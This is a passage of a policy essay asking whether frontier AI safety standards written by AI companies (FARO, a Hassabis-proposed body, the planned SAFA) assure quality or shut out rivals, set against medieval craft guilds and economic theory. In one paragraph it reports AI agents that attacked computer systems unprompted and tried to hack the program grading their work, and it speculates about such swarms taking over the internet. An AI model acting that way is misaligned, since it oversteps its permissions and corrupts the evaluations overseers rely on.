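# Industry-written AI safety standards: quality assurance or barriers to entry

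## What guilds were and what AI companies are now drafting

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The handful of companies that build them also write many of their safety rules, including which dangerous abilities to test for before release, how to protect models from theft, and when to report accidents to the authorities. An industry-written standard is a safety rule, test or procedure written mainly by the companies it applies to. It may stay voluntary, or a legislature may later write it into law.

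The question of whether such standards make AI safer or mainly protect the companies that write them has some urgency in late 2026. In September, Stan (2026) relayed reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies planned to set up their own standards body, with no government agency above it, by the end of the year or early in 2027. A Californian law in force since January 2026 also requires large developers to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices", so the practices the industry agrees on already carry some legal weight.

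Producers have long written the rules of their own trades. European craftsmen did so for some seven centuries, and they left a record long enough to debate.

### Craft guilds

A craft guild was an association of the masters of one trade in one town or region, with legal power over who could practise it and how. Guilds appear in the records of Rhineland towns from about 1100, and the weavers of London were paying the king for their privileges by 1130. Around 1268 Étienne Boileau, the royal provost of Paris, collected the rules of about a hundred Parisian trades in a single book. Most sizeable towns in western and central Europe came to have guilds, many of which kept their powers until governments took them away, in France in 1791, Prussia in 1810 and 1811, and Austria in 1859.

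A town council or a ruler gave a guild its powers by granting the masters a charter. The masters drafted detailed ordinances under it, and the council could usually amend or strike these out. The most important power was control over admission. In a town with a weavers' guild, an outsider could not lawfully set up as a weaver. Joining required an apprenticeship of several years (usually seven in London), often some years of paid work as a journeyman, and then a fee. Many German guilds also required a masterpiece, a test object for the masters to judge, and some required proof of legitimate birth. Most guilds barred women from becoming masters, and most barred Jews altogether.

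Guild officers, called wardens or searchers in England, inspected materials and finished goods in workshops. They could seize bad work and fine its maker. Hallmarks on silver survive from this system. An English statute of 1300 forbade goldsmiths to release a silver vessel until the wardens of the craft had tested the metal and stamped it with a leopard's head. Many ordinances also limited how many apprentices or looms one master could keep, and some fixed wages or minimum prices, although towns usually set the price of bread.

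The comparison with AI rests on one shared feature, that producers write the rules for everyone in their trade. It is otherwise loose. A guild governed one trade in one town, and the town's courts backed its rules, whereas most AI standards are still voluntary and the companies that write them sell worldwide. Historians disagree about whether guild rules protected customers or the masters' incomes, and the same ordinance could well have done some of both.

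### The economists' terms

The dispute over guilds, like the one over AI standards, runs on a few terms from economics.

Arguments for having standards rely mostly on two concepts, information asymmetry and externalities. Information asymmetry occurs when the seller knows the quality of a product and the buyer cannot check it. A smith, for example, knows how much copper went into a silver cup, but the customer cannot tell by looking. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller, as when a tannery fouls the water of a village downstream.

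The other terms appear mostly in arguments about who gains. An incumbent is a company or master already established in the market. A barrier to entry is a cost or rule that newcomers must overcome and that incumbents do not face or can bear more easily. If a bakers' guild introduces a large admission fee, for example, its existing members never pay it. Rent, in economics, is income above what a producer would earn under open competition. If competition would push the price of a loaf down to four pence and the guild's bakers can charge five, the extra penny is rent. Regulatory capture is the shaping of public rules to serve the regulated industry. The rules may become stricter for rivals, as when taxi owners persuade a city to freeze the number of licences, or weaker for everyone, as when mine owners persuade a ministry to halve its inspections.

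### Who writes the rules for frontier AI

The least binding rules are the ones each company writes for itself, because the company can change them unless a law prevents it. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A typical framework sets a threshold, such as a model being able to give a beginner real help towards a biological weapon. It commits the company to test for that capability at intervals and lists the extra security or limits on release that follow if a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish one. MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025) reported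 that at least 12 companies had a framework by November 2025, over twice as many as at the start of that year.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders promised to pool their technical expertise, improve the tests for advanced models and build a public library of solutions "to support industry best practices and standards". The Forum can publish and recommend, but it cannot punish members, and companies outside it have no obligations to it.

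International technical committees work more slowly and admit more people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, run a joint committee on AI in which national standards bodies vote and send experts, many of them company employees. In 2023 it produced ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Standards work on frontier models is more recent. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), an announcement by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), invited industry, government, academics and civil society in June to help write a risk framework for the most advanced general-purpose systems through the US committee INCITS. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) had instead proposed a central role for government AI safety institutes,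 linking several parallel standards efforts. Committee standards are also voluntary until a contract or law refers to them.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is closer to law. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to document them and, for the most capable ones, to assess and reduce risks to the public at large. The Code sets out how providers can meet these duties. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office, rather than the companies, chaired the drafting. Roughly a thousand participants commented on successive drafts, and model providers had separate workshops with the chairs. The final text appeared in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, which covers only the most capable models, calls for a framework much like those the companies had already published. It also calls for a report to the AI Office on each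 model, outside evaluation in many cases, and notice of serious incidents.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still show by other means that they comply with the duties underlying it. The AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories in August 2025 and records that Meta declined. Amazon, IBM and the French company Mistral also signed, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

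California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, binds companies directly. State senator Scott Wiener sponsored it, drawing on the work of an expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter Wiener bill the year before. Large frontier developers, defined by computing power and revenue, must publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. The framework must describe how the company takes account of national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but the law doesn't define that consensus or specify who determines it. The law also requires a public report with each new frontier model and notice to the state of critical safety incidents, protects whistleblowers, and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found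 that the EU regime covers more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law. In both California and the EU, though, the central document is one that each company writes about itself.

### From FARO to SAFA

No federal law does for the whole United States what SB 53 does for California, and during 2026 the companies offered to help fill the gap. They took up an idea from outside the companies. In April, a contributor to the legal publication Lawfare proposed that Washington regulate frontier AI through something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry pays for and that writes and enforces rules for its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. This is a public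 backstop, meaning a government power to approve, overrule or replace what an industry-run body does.

Federal policy at this point relied on voluntary cooperation. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), told security and civilian agencies to examine the most advanced models more closely. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing models from the leading developers under voluntary agreements. The AI Governance Handbook notes that CAISI had no statutory power to require the testing.

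Later in June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal AI policy. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) took up the FINRA idea and proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The industry would fund it and a federal agency would oversee it; Google suggested the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department. Independent directors would share the board with industry representatives. Google's list of precedents included FINRA, the state bar associations and the body that sets reliability rules for the North American power grid. Google described such organisations as subject to the "ultimate veto" of a government agency.

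A company would become a member by developing a frontier model. At first, a model would count as frontier if its training compute passed a threshold. The FARO or the government's standards institute could later replace that test with a measure of what a model can do. Members would publish a safety framework and pay independent auditors to check once a year whether they had followed it. These procedural audits would not assess whether the framework was strict enough. Before releasing a materially new model, members would attest to the FARO that they had followed their framework. Google wanted auditors to work from a predefined set of documents, companies to have a chance to fix problems before the audit report became final, and the final reports to go to the FARO in confidence. Audits against substantive standards would begin once the FARO had adopted some. It could draw them from ISO, ANSI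 and the guidelines of industry bodies like the Frontier Model Forum, so work that companies had done together for voluntary use could become a condition of selling a model in the United States.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own proposal. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for an American "Standards Body" modeled on FINRA, with federal oversight, mostly industry funding, and a board that would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The plan differs from Google's paper mainly in its emphasis on testing models. The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above them would count as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin. At first, labs would voluntarily submit such models up to 30 days before release, and the tests would cover hacking and biology abilities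 as well as signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the US market.

Hassabis expected the labs to help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret from the labs, because a company that knows the questions can train a model to answer them. Models below the frontier, such as those from startups or universities, would be exempt. If things became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

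Hassabis wanted the body at work "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Claims Journal (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg story, reported praise from the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI and from Elon Musk. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger, a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with power to block a release from its first day. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy at the Council on Foreign Relations, called a FINRA-like body reasonable in principle and listed what Hassabis had left open, including how the body would be funded, whether labs would have to give it access, and how to classify findings that were themselves dangerous. It also noted that public governors must outnumber industry governors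 on FINRA's own board.

For some weeks the government looked ready to build it. Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation of companies with state-of-the-art models, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. By 28 August, *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) described its progress as stalled. The draft is separate from the order of 2 June, which remains in force.

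The companies went ahead without the government. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation on 15 September that the three were working together. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported the plan's tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李's detailed summary of that story, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

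SAFA's planned work resembles FARO's. It would support third-party testing before models are deployed, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for outside auditors. The reported plan includes no federal agency to oversee SAFA, whereas FARO and the Hassabis body both had a public backstop.

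In September the working group had also not settled the terms of membership, or whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources for the job. SAFA would write the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment. The group did not expect the first round to cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run or change them and the developer cannot withdraw them. These developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Stan noted that nobody had set out what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules.

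It had no leader either. Candidates under discussion included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. For scientific adviser, the group had considered Beth Barnes, the founder of the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. 李 cautioned that the group had not yet approached everyone on the list. It had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

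SAFA's status in early December 2026 is unconfirmed. There is no public sign that it has launched, the latest detailed accounts of the plan date from late September, and the companies' target window extends into early 2027.

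## The case that producers' own standards assure quality

Defenders of producer-written standards usually start with information asymmetry. A bank that rents an AI model, for instance, can't easily find out how the model behaves when someone tries to misuse it. Defenders argue that if nobody vouches for quality, careful producers suffer along with their customers.

### Lemons and minimum standards

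The economist George Akerlof gave this argument its standard form in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after the slang for bad used cars. Owners know which cars are lemons and buyers do not, so buyers offer one price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average quality falls, buyers lower their offers, and owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

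Akerlof's numerical example, rescaled, shows how far this can go. The quality of sellers' units is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Sellers will accept any price at least equal to their unit's quality, and competing buyers will pay 1.5 times the average quality they expect. A unit of quality 80 is worth 80 to its seller and 120 to a buyer, so ideally every unit would be sold. But if the price starts at 100, every unit is offered, the average quality is 50, and buyers will pay only 75. At 75, the best quarter of sellers withdraw, the average falls to 37.5, and buyers will pay about 56. At any price, the average quality on offer is half the price, so buyers will pay only three-quarters of it, and the price falls until nothing is sold.

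Suppose an inspector now turns away every unit below some minimum quality, or floor. With a floor of 20, the price settles at 60, because the units on offer range in quality from 20 to 60, average 40, and are worth 60 to buyers. Sellers with units above 60 still stay out. With a floor of 33.3, the price reaches 100, and everyone with a unit above the floor sells. Raising the floor further brings in no new sellers and excludes some who would have traded. Each sale creates value equal to half the unit's quality, and the fourth column below averages this value over all potential sellers, including those who sell nothing.

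| Floor | Price | Share of sellers who trade | Total gain per potential seller | Profit of a seller of quality 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 60 | 40% | 8 | 0 |
| 33.3 | 100 | 67% | 22.2 | 5 |
| 60 | 120 | 40% | 16 | 25 |
| 90 | 142.5 | 10% | 4.75 | 47.5 |

If buyers could see quality for themselves, the total gain would be 25. A minimum quality standard of about a third would recover 22.2 of that gain in a market that had collapsed. This is the simplest case for guild wardens and their stamps.

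The last column, however, shows that once the floor is above 33.3, every seller who clears it earns more as it rises, up to the seller's own quality. If the members vote on raising the floor from 33.3 to 65, sellers between 65 and 100 gain, and they are a narrow majority of the membership. Once the others have left, a majority of those who remain would gain from raising it again to 82. A body that gave every potential seller equal weight would stop at 33.3, but one that answers only to its current members has reason to keep going. Buyers lose nothing in this example, because they bid against each other until they pay exactly what a unit is worth to them on average. In a real market, a higher floor would also hurt buyers who would have been content with something cheaper and worse.

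Hayne Leland, another American economist, worked out the general theory in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). He showed that quality tends to deteriorate in any market where buyers know less than sellers, and that a minimum standard, though rarely the ideal remedy, raises welfare in some cases. He also found that a standard set by the profession or industry itself will probably be too high. His theory is therefore the best justification for producers' standards, but it is also a reason not to let producers decide how strict those standards are.

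According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland also conceded that certification would probably do better than licensing. Licensing keeps unqualified sellers out of the market, while certification marks the goods that meet a standard and leaves everyone free to sell the rest unmarked. In the example above, a certificate at 33.3 achieves everything the ban did. A second certificate at about 11 would let the units between 11 and 33 sell as a separate class, raising the total gain to 24.7. Some of the AI industry's own work is on certification. In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it had helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write specifications that outside assessors can use to check AI products against international standards.

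Certificates only work if buyers care about what they certify, and buyers may not care about much of the danger from AI. If a model helps a stranger build a biological weapon, the victims are not the developer's customers, and a customer has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses such strangers. This externality reverses the producers' incentive. A stricter standard costs members money without raising the price they can charge, so they will tend to set it too low unless it also shuts out rivals. Leland's warning about excessive standards therefore applies to qualities that customers pay for, such as reliability or data protection. For harm to outsiders, an industry's own standard is more likely to be too lax.

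### Epstein's defence of the guilds

Historians used the same economics to defend the guilds. The most influential was Stephan R. Epstein, an economic historian at the London School of Economics. His 1998 article *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* opposed the view, common since the eighteenth century, that guilds were conspiracies against the public.

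Epstein gave most weight to training. A master invests in an apprentice early and can lose the apprentice to a rival just as the work becomes useful, so masters will train too few people unless some body enforces the contract on both sides. He also argued that guilds made up for the lack of a good patent system, because members could profit from a new technique for a while before others copied it, and journeymen carried techniques from town to town. Other historians on his side of the debate added the lemons problem, arguing that a guild's seal let distant customers judge quality they could not inspect themselves.

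Epstein's most general evidence that guilds really did these things was that they prospered for more than 500 years while competing with rural industry. In rural industry, merchants handed out raw materials to cottagers who worked for low pay, often beyond the reach of any guild. On this argument, if guild rules had only raised costs, rural industry should have taken the trade long before 1700. Epstein noted that the guilds ended because national states abolished them by decree, not because they failed in competition.

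This is an argument from selection, like inferring that a firm must be doing something right because it has stayed in business for a century. In *Rehabilitating the guilds* (2008), Sheilagh Ogilvie, the leading critic of the guilds among economic historians, argued that long survival doesn't show that an institution is efficient. In her account, guilds lasted because they moved resources to powerful groups, while harming quality, skills and innovation. She added that industry flourished where guilds decayed.

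Ogilvie has the stronger argument about what survival shows. Long life is good evidence for a firm because its customers can leave. A guild's customers often could not, because its charter made it unlawful for anyone else in the town to serve them, so its survival may show little more than the power of the people who wanted the charter kept. The abolition of guilds by decree doesn't help Epstein much either, since they also owed their existence to rulers and councils and so had not faced much of a market test. The same caution applies to FINRA, the companies' favourite precedent. FINRA and its predecessor have overseen American brokers since the 1930s, but the law requires most brokerage firms to belong, so its age alone does not show that it works well.

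Epstein's reply on the evidence was stronger. The survival of guilds would be informative in places where their powers were weak enough for customers and craftsmen to avoid them, and England and the Low Countries are the obvious candidates. In *Craft guilds in the pre-modern economy*, Epstein (2008) argued that Ogilvie underrated what guilds did in those places and wrongly treated her own case, the worsted cloth industry of Württemberg in south-western Germany, as typical of Europe. If Württemberg's guilds were unusually harmful, a general verdict can't rest on them. Epstein asked for more numbers from each region, which seems right, because neither the length of guild history nor one duchy's experience can show whether inspection improved the cloth.

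### What the AI companies argue

The AI companies don't appeal to guilds, but much of their case is similar to the one made for guilds. Some of their support comes from the buyers' side of the market. According to Fortune (2026), endorsers of Hassabis's standards body included the heads of Block, a payments company, and Box, a file-storage company, neither of which builds frontier models.

The companies argue, in part, that nobody else knows enough to set the standards. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need to weigh complicated trade-offs. Anthropic feared in 2023 and 2024 that an early law would impose pointless requirements and miss the real dangers, so it backed laws, such as SB 53, that made developers disclose their safety procedures. Hassabis wanted his standards body to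 be funded mostly by industry because it would need to hire world-class researchers and pay for the computing power for large-scale tests.

Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that laws alone will not make advanced AI safe and that labs also need concrete practices. The first is monitoring for models that pursue an objective in ways their developers did not intend, including during training. It is hard to write a good rule about this behavior without having observed it.

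Much of the counterargument comes from the companies' own texts. OpenAI reported in June that work with CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards against biological misuse "led to concrete improvements in our systems". Government testers therefore found things worth fixing that the company had not already fixed.

Developers can also grant outsiders access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's, so that they could check training as well as finished models. He pointed to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. He committed Anthropic to the plan in September, and the evaluators had started work by November.

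The people who make the expertise argument don't conclude that the companies should draft the standards alone, either. Hassabis wanted the labs' role in writing tests to shrink as the standards body gained skill. In the essay where he made the Hayekian point, Amodei called for qualified third parties to run mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. The government would be able to block a release based on the results. The argument supports only the claim that a standards writer has to consult the labs and needs a lot of money, some of which could reasonably come from them.

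Developers also have limited knowledge of their own models, so an industry could follow its own best practice faithfully and still be wrong about what is safe. Unlike a smith, who knows how much copper went into the cup, the developer of a frontier model doesn't know everything the model can do, which is why it runs tests. Hassabis wrote that advances at the frontier are "outpacing our understanding of the technology". The inspector in the lemons example can see quality perfectly, but nobody can yet do that for the most dangerous abilities of AI models. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, made the related objection that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

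The companies also argue that an accident at one of them is a problem for all of them. Their main example is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. As Amodei described it, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he thought that a swarm with similar faults and greater abilities might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. Similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

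A careful company can have a selfish reason to police a careless one. Lehane wrote that a technical lead will matter little if people and institutions do not trust AI enough to adopt it. If the public can't tell labs apart, a disaster at the worst lab will drive customers away from the best and perhaps lead to a harsh law for all of them. The American nuclear industry began reviewing its own plants after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident for much the same reason.

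But a shared reputation suffers only from accidents that become public, so it also gives members a reason to keep accidents quiet. It therefore matters a lot who must be told about an incident. Lehane's essay supports a duty to tell any organisation whose security a model has breached, if the model gained access to protected systems or confidential information, which would counter that incentive.

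The reputation argument is also in tension with another of Amodei's beliefs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread because outsiders notice them. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he reported that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always take an interest in the practice. This only works if recruits can tell the labs apart. If customers can too, an accident will mostly hurt the company that had it, and the others have less reason to police it. Perhaps both mechanisms work, but on different people, since job candidates read safety policies and most voters don't. Neither mechanism makes a company take into account the losses of people who never deal with it.

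The companies' most serious argument is about competition. Suppose two labs have each finished a model and can either spend three months testing it or release it now. Both would rather that both test than that neither does, but each wins customers by releasing early whatever the other does, so both release early. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei and Hassabis have both spoken of a "race to the bottom", Hassabis at an event that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June.

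OpenAI has made this argument repeatedly. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called on the frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles and on ways to reduce the pressure to race. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, proposes common safety standards, arguing that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. At each of a series of capability thresholds, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), on the news site ai-today.org, noted that OpenAI had not specified the exact threshold or how a lab would pass the check.

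The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it supports rules that somebody enforces. If the two labs sign a promise to test for three months, each still gains by quietly testing for one. In 2025 OpenAI likened shared AI standards to building codes and fire standards, which it credited with saving countless lives, but those rules were enforced. Private bodies wrote many of the early American fire rules, and builders had to obey them because cities made them law. Fire insurers did much of the drafting, and they lost money when a rule was too weak because they paid for the fires. By contrast, much of the harm from a weak AI rule would fall on people other than the developers who wrote it.

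An agreement to slow down also protects whoever is ahead when it takes effect. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race makes harm more likely but doubted that the industry should be allowed to police itself. He observed that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. The leader's advantage doesn't make a limit a bad idea, since the danger may be real whoever gains from reducing it, but it is a reason for someone else to set the limit. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law in most countries restricts agreements between rivals about how fast to release new products.

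None of the three companies says it wants industry rules alone. Like Hassabis and Amodei, Lehane wanted a role for government. He wrote that industry standards would complement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them, and that accountable public standards should supersede the present arrangement, in which frontier labs largely set their own rules. He also said that OpenAI would work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support". SAFA, whose outline The Information reported two weeks later, is consistent with that position as an interim step. But the companies' best argument, the one about the race, supports public enforcement, which the plan leaves out.

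## The case that producers' own standards keep rivals out

Critics of producer-written standards focus more on who gains from a safety rule than on why a company supports it. A rule that costs its authors money can still raise their profits if it costs their rivals more. This can happen even when the companies are sincere about safety, so their sincerity does not answer the criticism.

### From Adam Smith to the bootleggers

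In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith attacked the guilds, which he called corporations. He wrote that people of the same trade seldom meet without the talk ending in "a conspiracy against the public", and he explained how a corporation strengthens such a conspiracy. An informal agreement to hold up prices needs every tradesman's consent and ends when one of them changes his mind, but a corporation can pass a bylaw by majority vote and fine anyone who breaks it. Smith thought that no tolerable law could stop tradesmen from meeting, but that the law should do nothing to make their meetings easier.

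Adam Smith also rejected the claim that trades needed guilds to keep up the quality of work. He thought workmen behave well because they are afraid of losing customers. This argument works well for shoes but poorly for products that endanger people who never buy them.

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, extended Smith's suspicion to government regulators. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) he argued that industries usually seek regulation and that it mainly benefits them, because the state can forbid newcomers and a company can't. He pointed out that the American aviation board had not approved any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The few companies in an industry organise to get such a rule because each gains a lot from it, and they meet little resistance because it costs each of their millions of customers so little that they hardly notice.

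Stigler also studied the limits that American states put on truck weights in the early 1930s. These had a respectable public purpose, since heavy trucks damage roads. But states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where trucks took little business from the railways because railway hauls were long.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how a rule that limits competition finds its public justification. Laws in parts of the American South closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained a day without legal competition. The two groups never had to meet, and politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons in public while also pleasing the bootleggers.

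The sellers in such a coalition often care more about the details than the campaigners do. When Congress tightened the clean-air law in 1977, environmentalists wanted cleaner power stations, and the eastern coal industry wanted protection from the cleaner coal mined in the West. The resulting rules effectively required new power stations to install expensive scrubbers whatever coal they burned, which removed much of the reason to buy western coal. The air got cleaner, but at a higher cost than necessary, and the extra spending protected eastern mines.

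### How a costly rule can pay

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the mechanism in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). An incumbent gains from a rule that raises its unit cost if the market price rises by more, as long as it does not lose too many sales.

Suppose a large incumbent makes a product for 2 a unit and many small entrants make it for 4. Competition among the entrants holds the price at 4, so the incumbent earns a margin of 2. A new rule then requires every producer to pay for an audit that costs 100,000 a year. An entrant that sells 100,000 units has to add 1 to its unit cost, and the price rises to 5, because no entrant can stay in business for less. The incumbent sells a million units, so its unit cost rises only to 2.1, its margin grows to 2.9, and it earns 900,000 a year more than before. Even if the higher price cut its sales by 30%, it would earn as much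 as it did without the rule.

The incumbent gains whether or not the audit makes the product safer, so its support is not evidence that the audit does. The audit may still be well worth having. The incumbent's gain depends on how the rule is designed, as variations on the example show.

| Rule | Entrants' unit cost, which sets the price | Incumbent's unit cost | Incumbent's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
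| No rule | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Same audit fee for every company | 5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Same extra cost on every unit sold | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Audit fee, with small producers exempt | 4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

If the rule adds 1 to everyone's unit cost, the incumbent gains nothing. If it exempts the entrants, the incumbent pays for the audit and can't recover the money, because the price stays at 4. The critics' argument therefore holds only if the rule has large fixed costs and also applies to the producers who set the price.

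A rule can also favour one way of working over another. In a lawsuit that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company alleged that the large mechanised mines had agreed on an industry-wide wage with the miners' union. The large mines could afford it because they employed few men per ton, but many small mines relied much more on labour and could not.

### Ogilvie's account of the guilds

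Sheilagh Ogilvie, Epstein's opponent in the dispute over guild survival, thinks the guilds kept rivals out more directly, with the help of the courts. In *The Economics of Guilds* (2014), she describes a bargain that let masters and rulers extract money neither could have extracted alone. The masters obtained exclusive rights to a trade, earned rents from them, and passed part of the rents to the rulers, who enforced the rights.

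In her examples, courts punished outsiders, guild members and customers. In 1742 a German town court jailed a villager's wife after the local nailsmith complained that she was dealing in foreign nails. In 1669 another court fined the weaver Hannss Schrotter about a maidservant's yearly wage for letting a female servant weave. In 1662 a count's court in Bohemia fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild.

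Defenders of the guilds reply that people often evaded such rules. Ogilvie agrees that they did. But guilds hired spies and went to court to protect their privileges, and outsiders paid to obtain them or moved away to escape them. People rarely spend money on rules that have no effect. Evasion also pushed trade into a black market where sellers risked prosecution. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*, Ogilvie accepts that some guilds did little harm, such as those in Amsterdam, which charged low fees and sometimes admitted women and Jews. She attributes this to the guilds being too weak to do more harm.

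Much of this argument used to rest on case studies, including Ogilvie's study of Württemberg, which Epstein called untypical. In *The European Guilds* (2019), she answers him with two databases. The larger has 12,051 entries, each describing something a guild or group of guilds did at a particular time and place, such as fixing a price or inspecting cloth. The other has 5,333 numerical entries, such as the share of new masters who were masters' sons. The material comes from 1,032 books, articles and documents, covers 23 present-day countries and runs from the tenth century to the nineteenth. She collected it, with good reason, because almost any theory of guilds fits at least one guild.

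The collection is large but not necessarily representative. Most of what guilds did is recorded only in local documents such as court minutes, petitions and accounts, which survive for only a minority of guilds. Disputes left more records than routine dealings, so the sources probably make guilds look more combative than they were. De Vries (2019), an economic historian at Berkeley, called the book learned and comprehensive, but doubted that there was a secure way to reach a verdict from a mixture of recorded events, quoted rules and claims by interested parties.

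De Vries was least convinced by the final chapter, where Ogilvie finds that regions with weak guilds, Britain and the Low Countries, grew faster than those with strong ones. He thought it premature to credit the weak guilds, because north-western Europe differed from the rest of the continent in so many other ways. He also asked whether guilds sought rents any harder than modern professions do, since nearly every industry tries to keep newcomers out and win politicians' favour. The databases contain only guilds, so they can't be used to compare the two.

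Schalk (2020), a historian at Utrecht, called Ogilvie's book a seminal contribution but too one-sided. Ogilvie takes a high share of masters' sons among new masters as a sign that guilds favoured their own families. Schalk replied that sons commonly followed their fathers' occupations outside guilds too, so the share means little without a comparison. But he thought few historians today would deny that guilds sought rents at least to some degree.

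Historians still argue about how large the rents were and whether guilds gave something in return, but nearly all now agree that producers with legal power over entry will use it. That agreement is the most useful result for AI. SAFA, as reporters described it in September, would have no court that could jail its competitors, so the guild evidence bears more directly on Google's FARO proposal, under which federal law would eventually back standards that the industry had helped to write.

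### The AI version

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made the argument about frontier models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), published that summer. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for such models and ways to enforce them, possibly including licences. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

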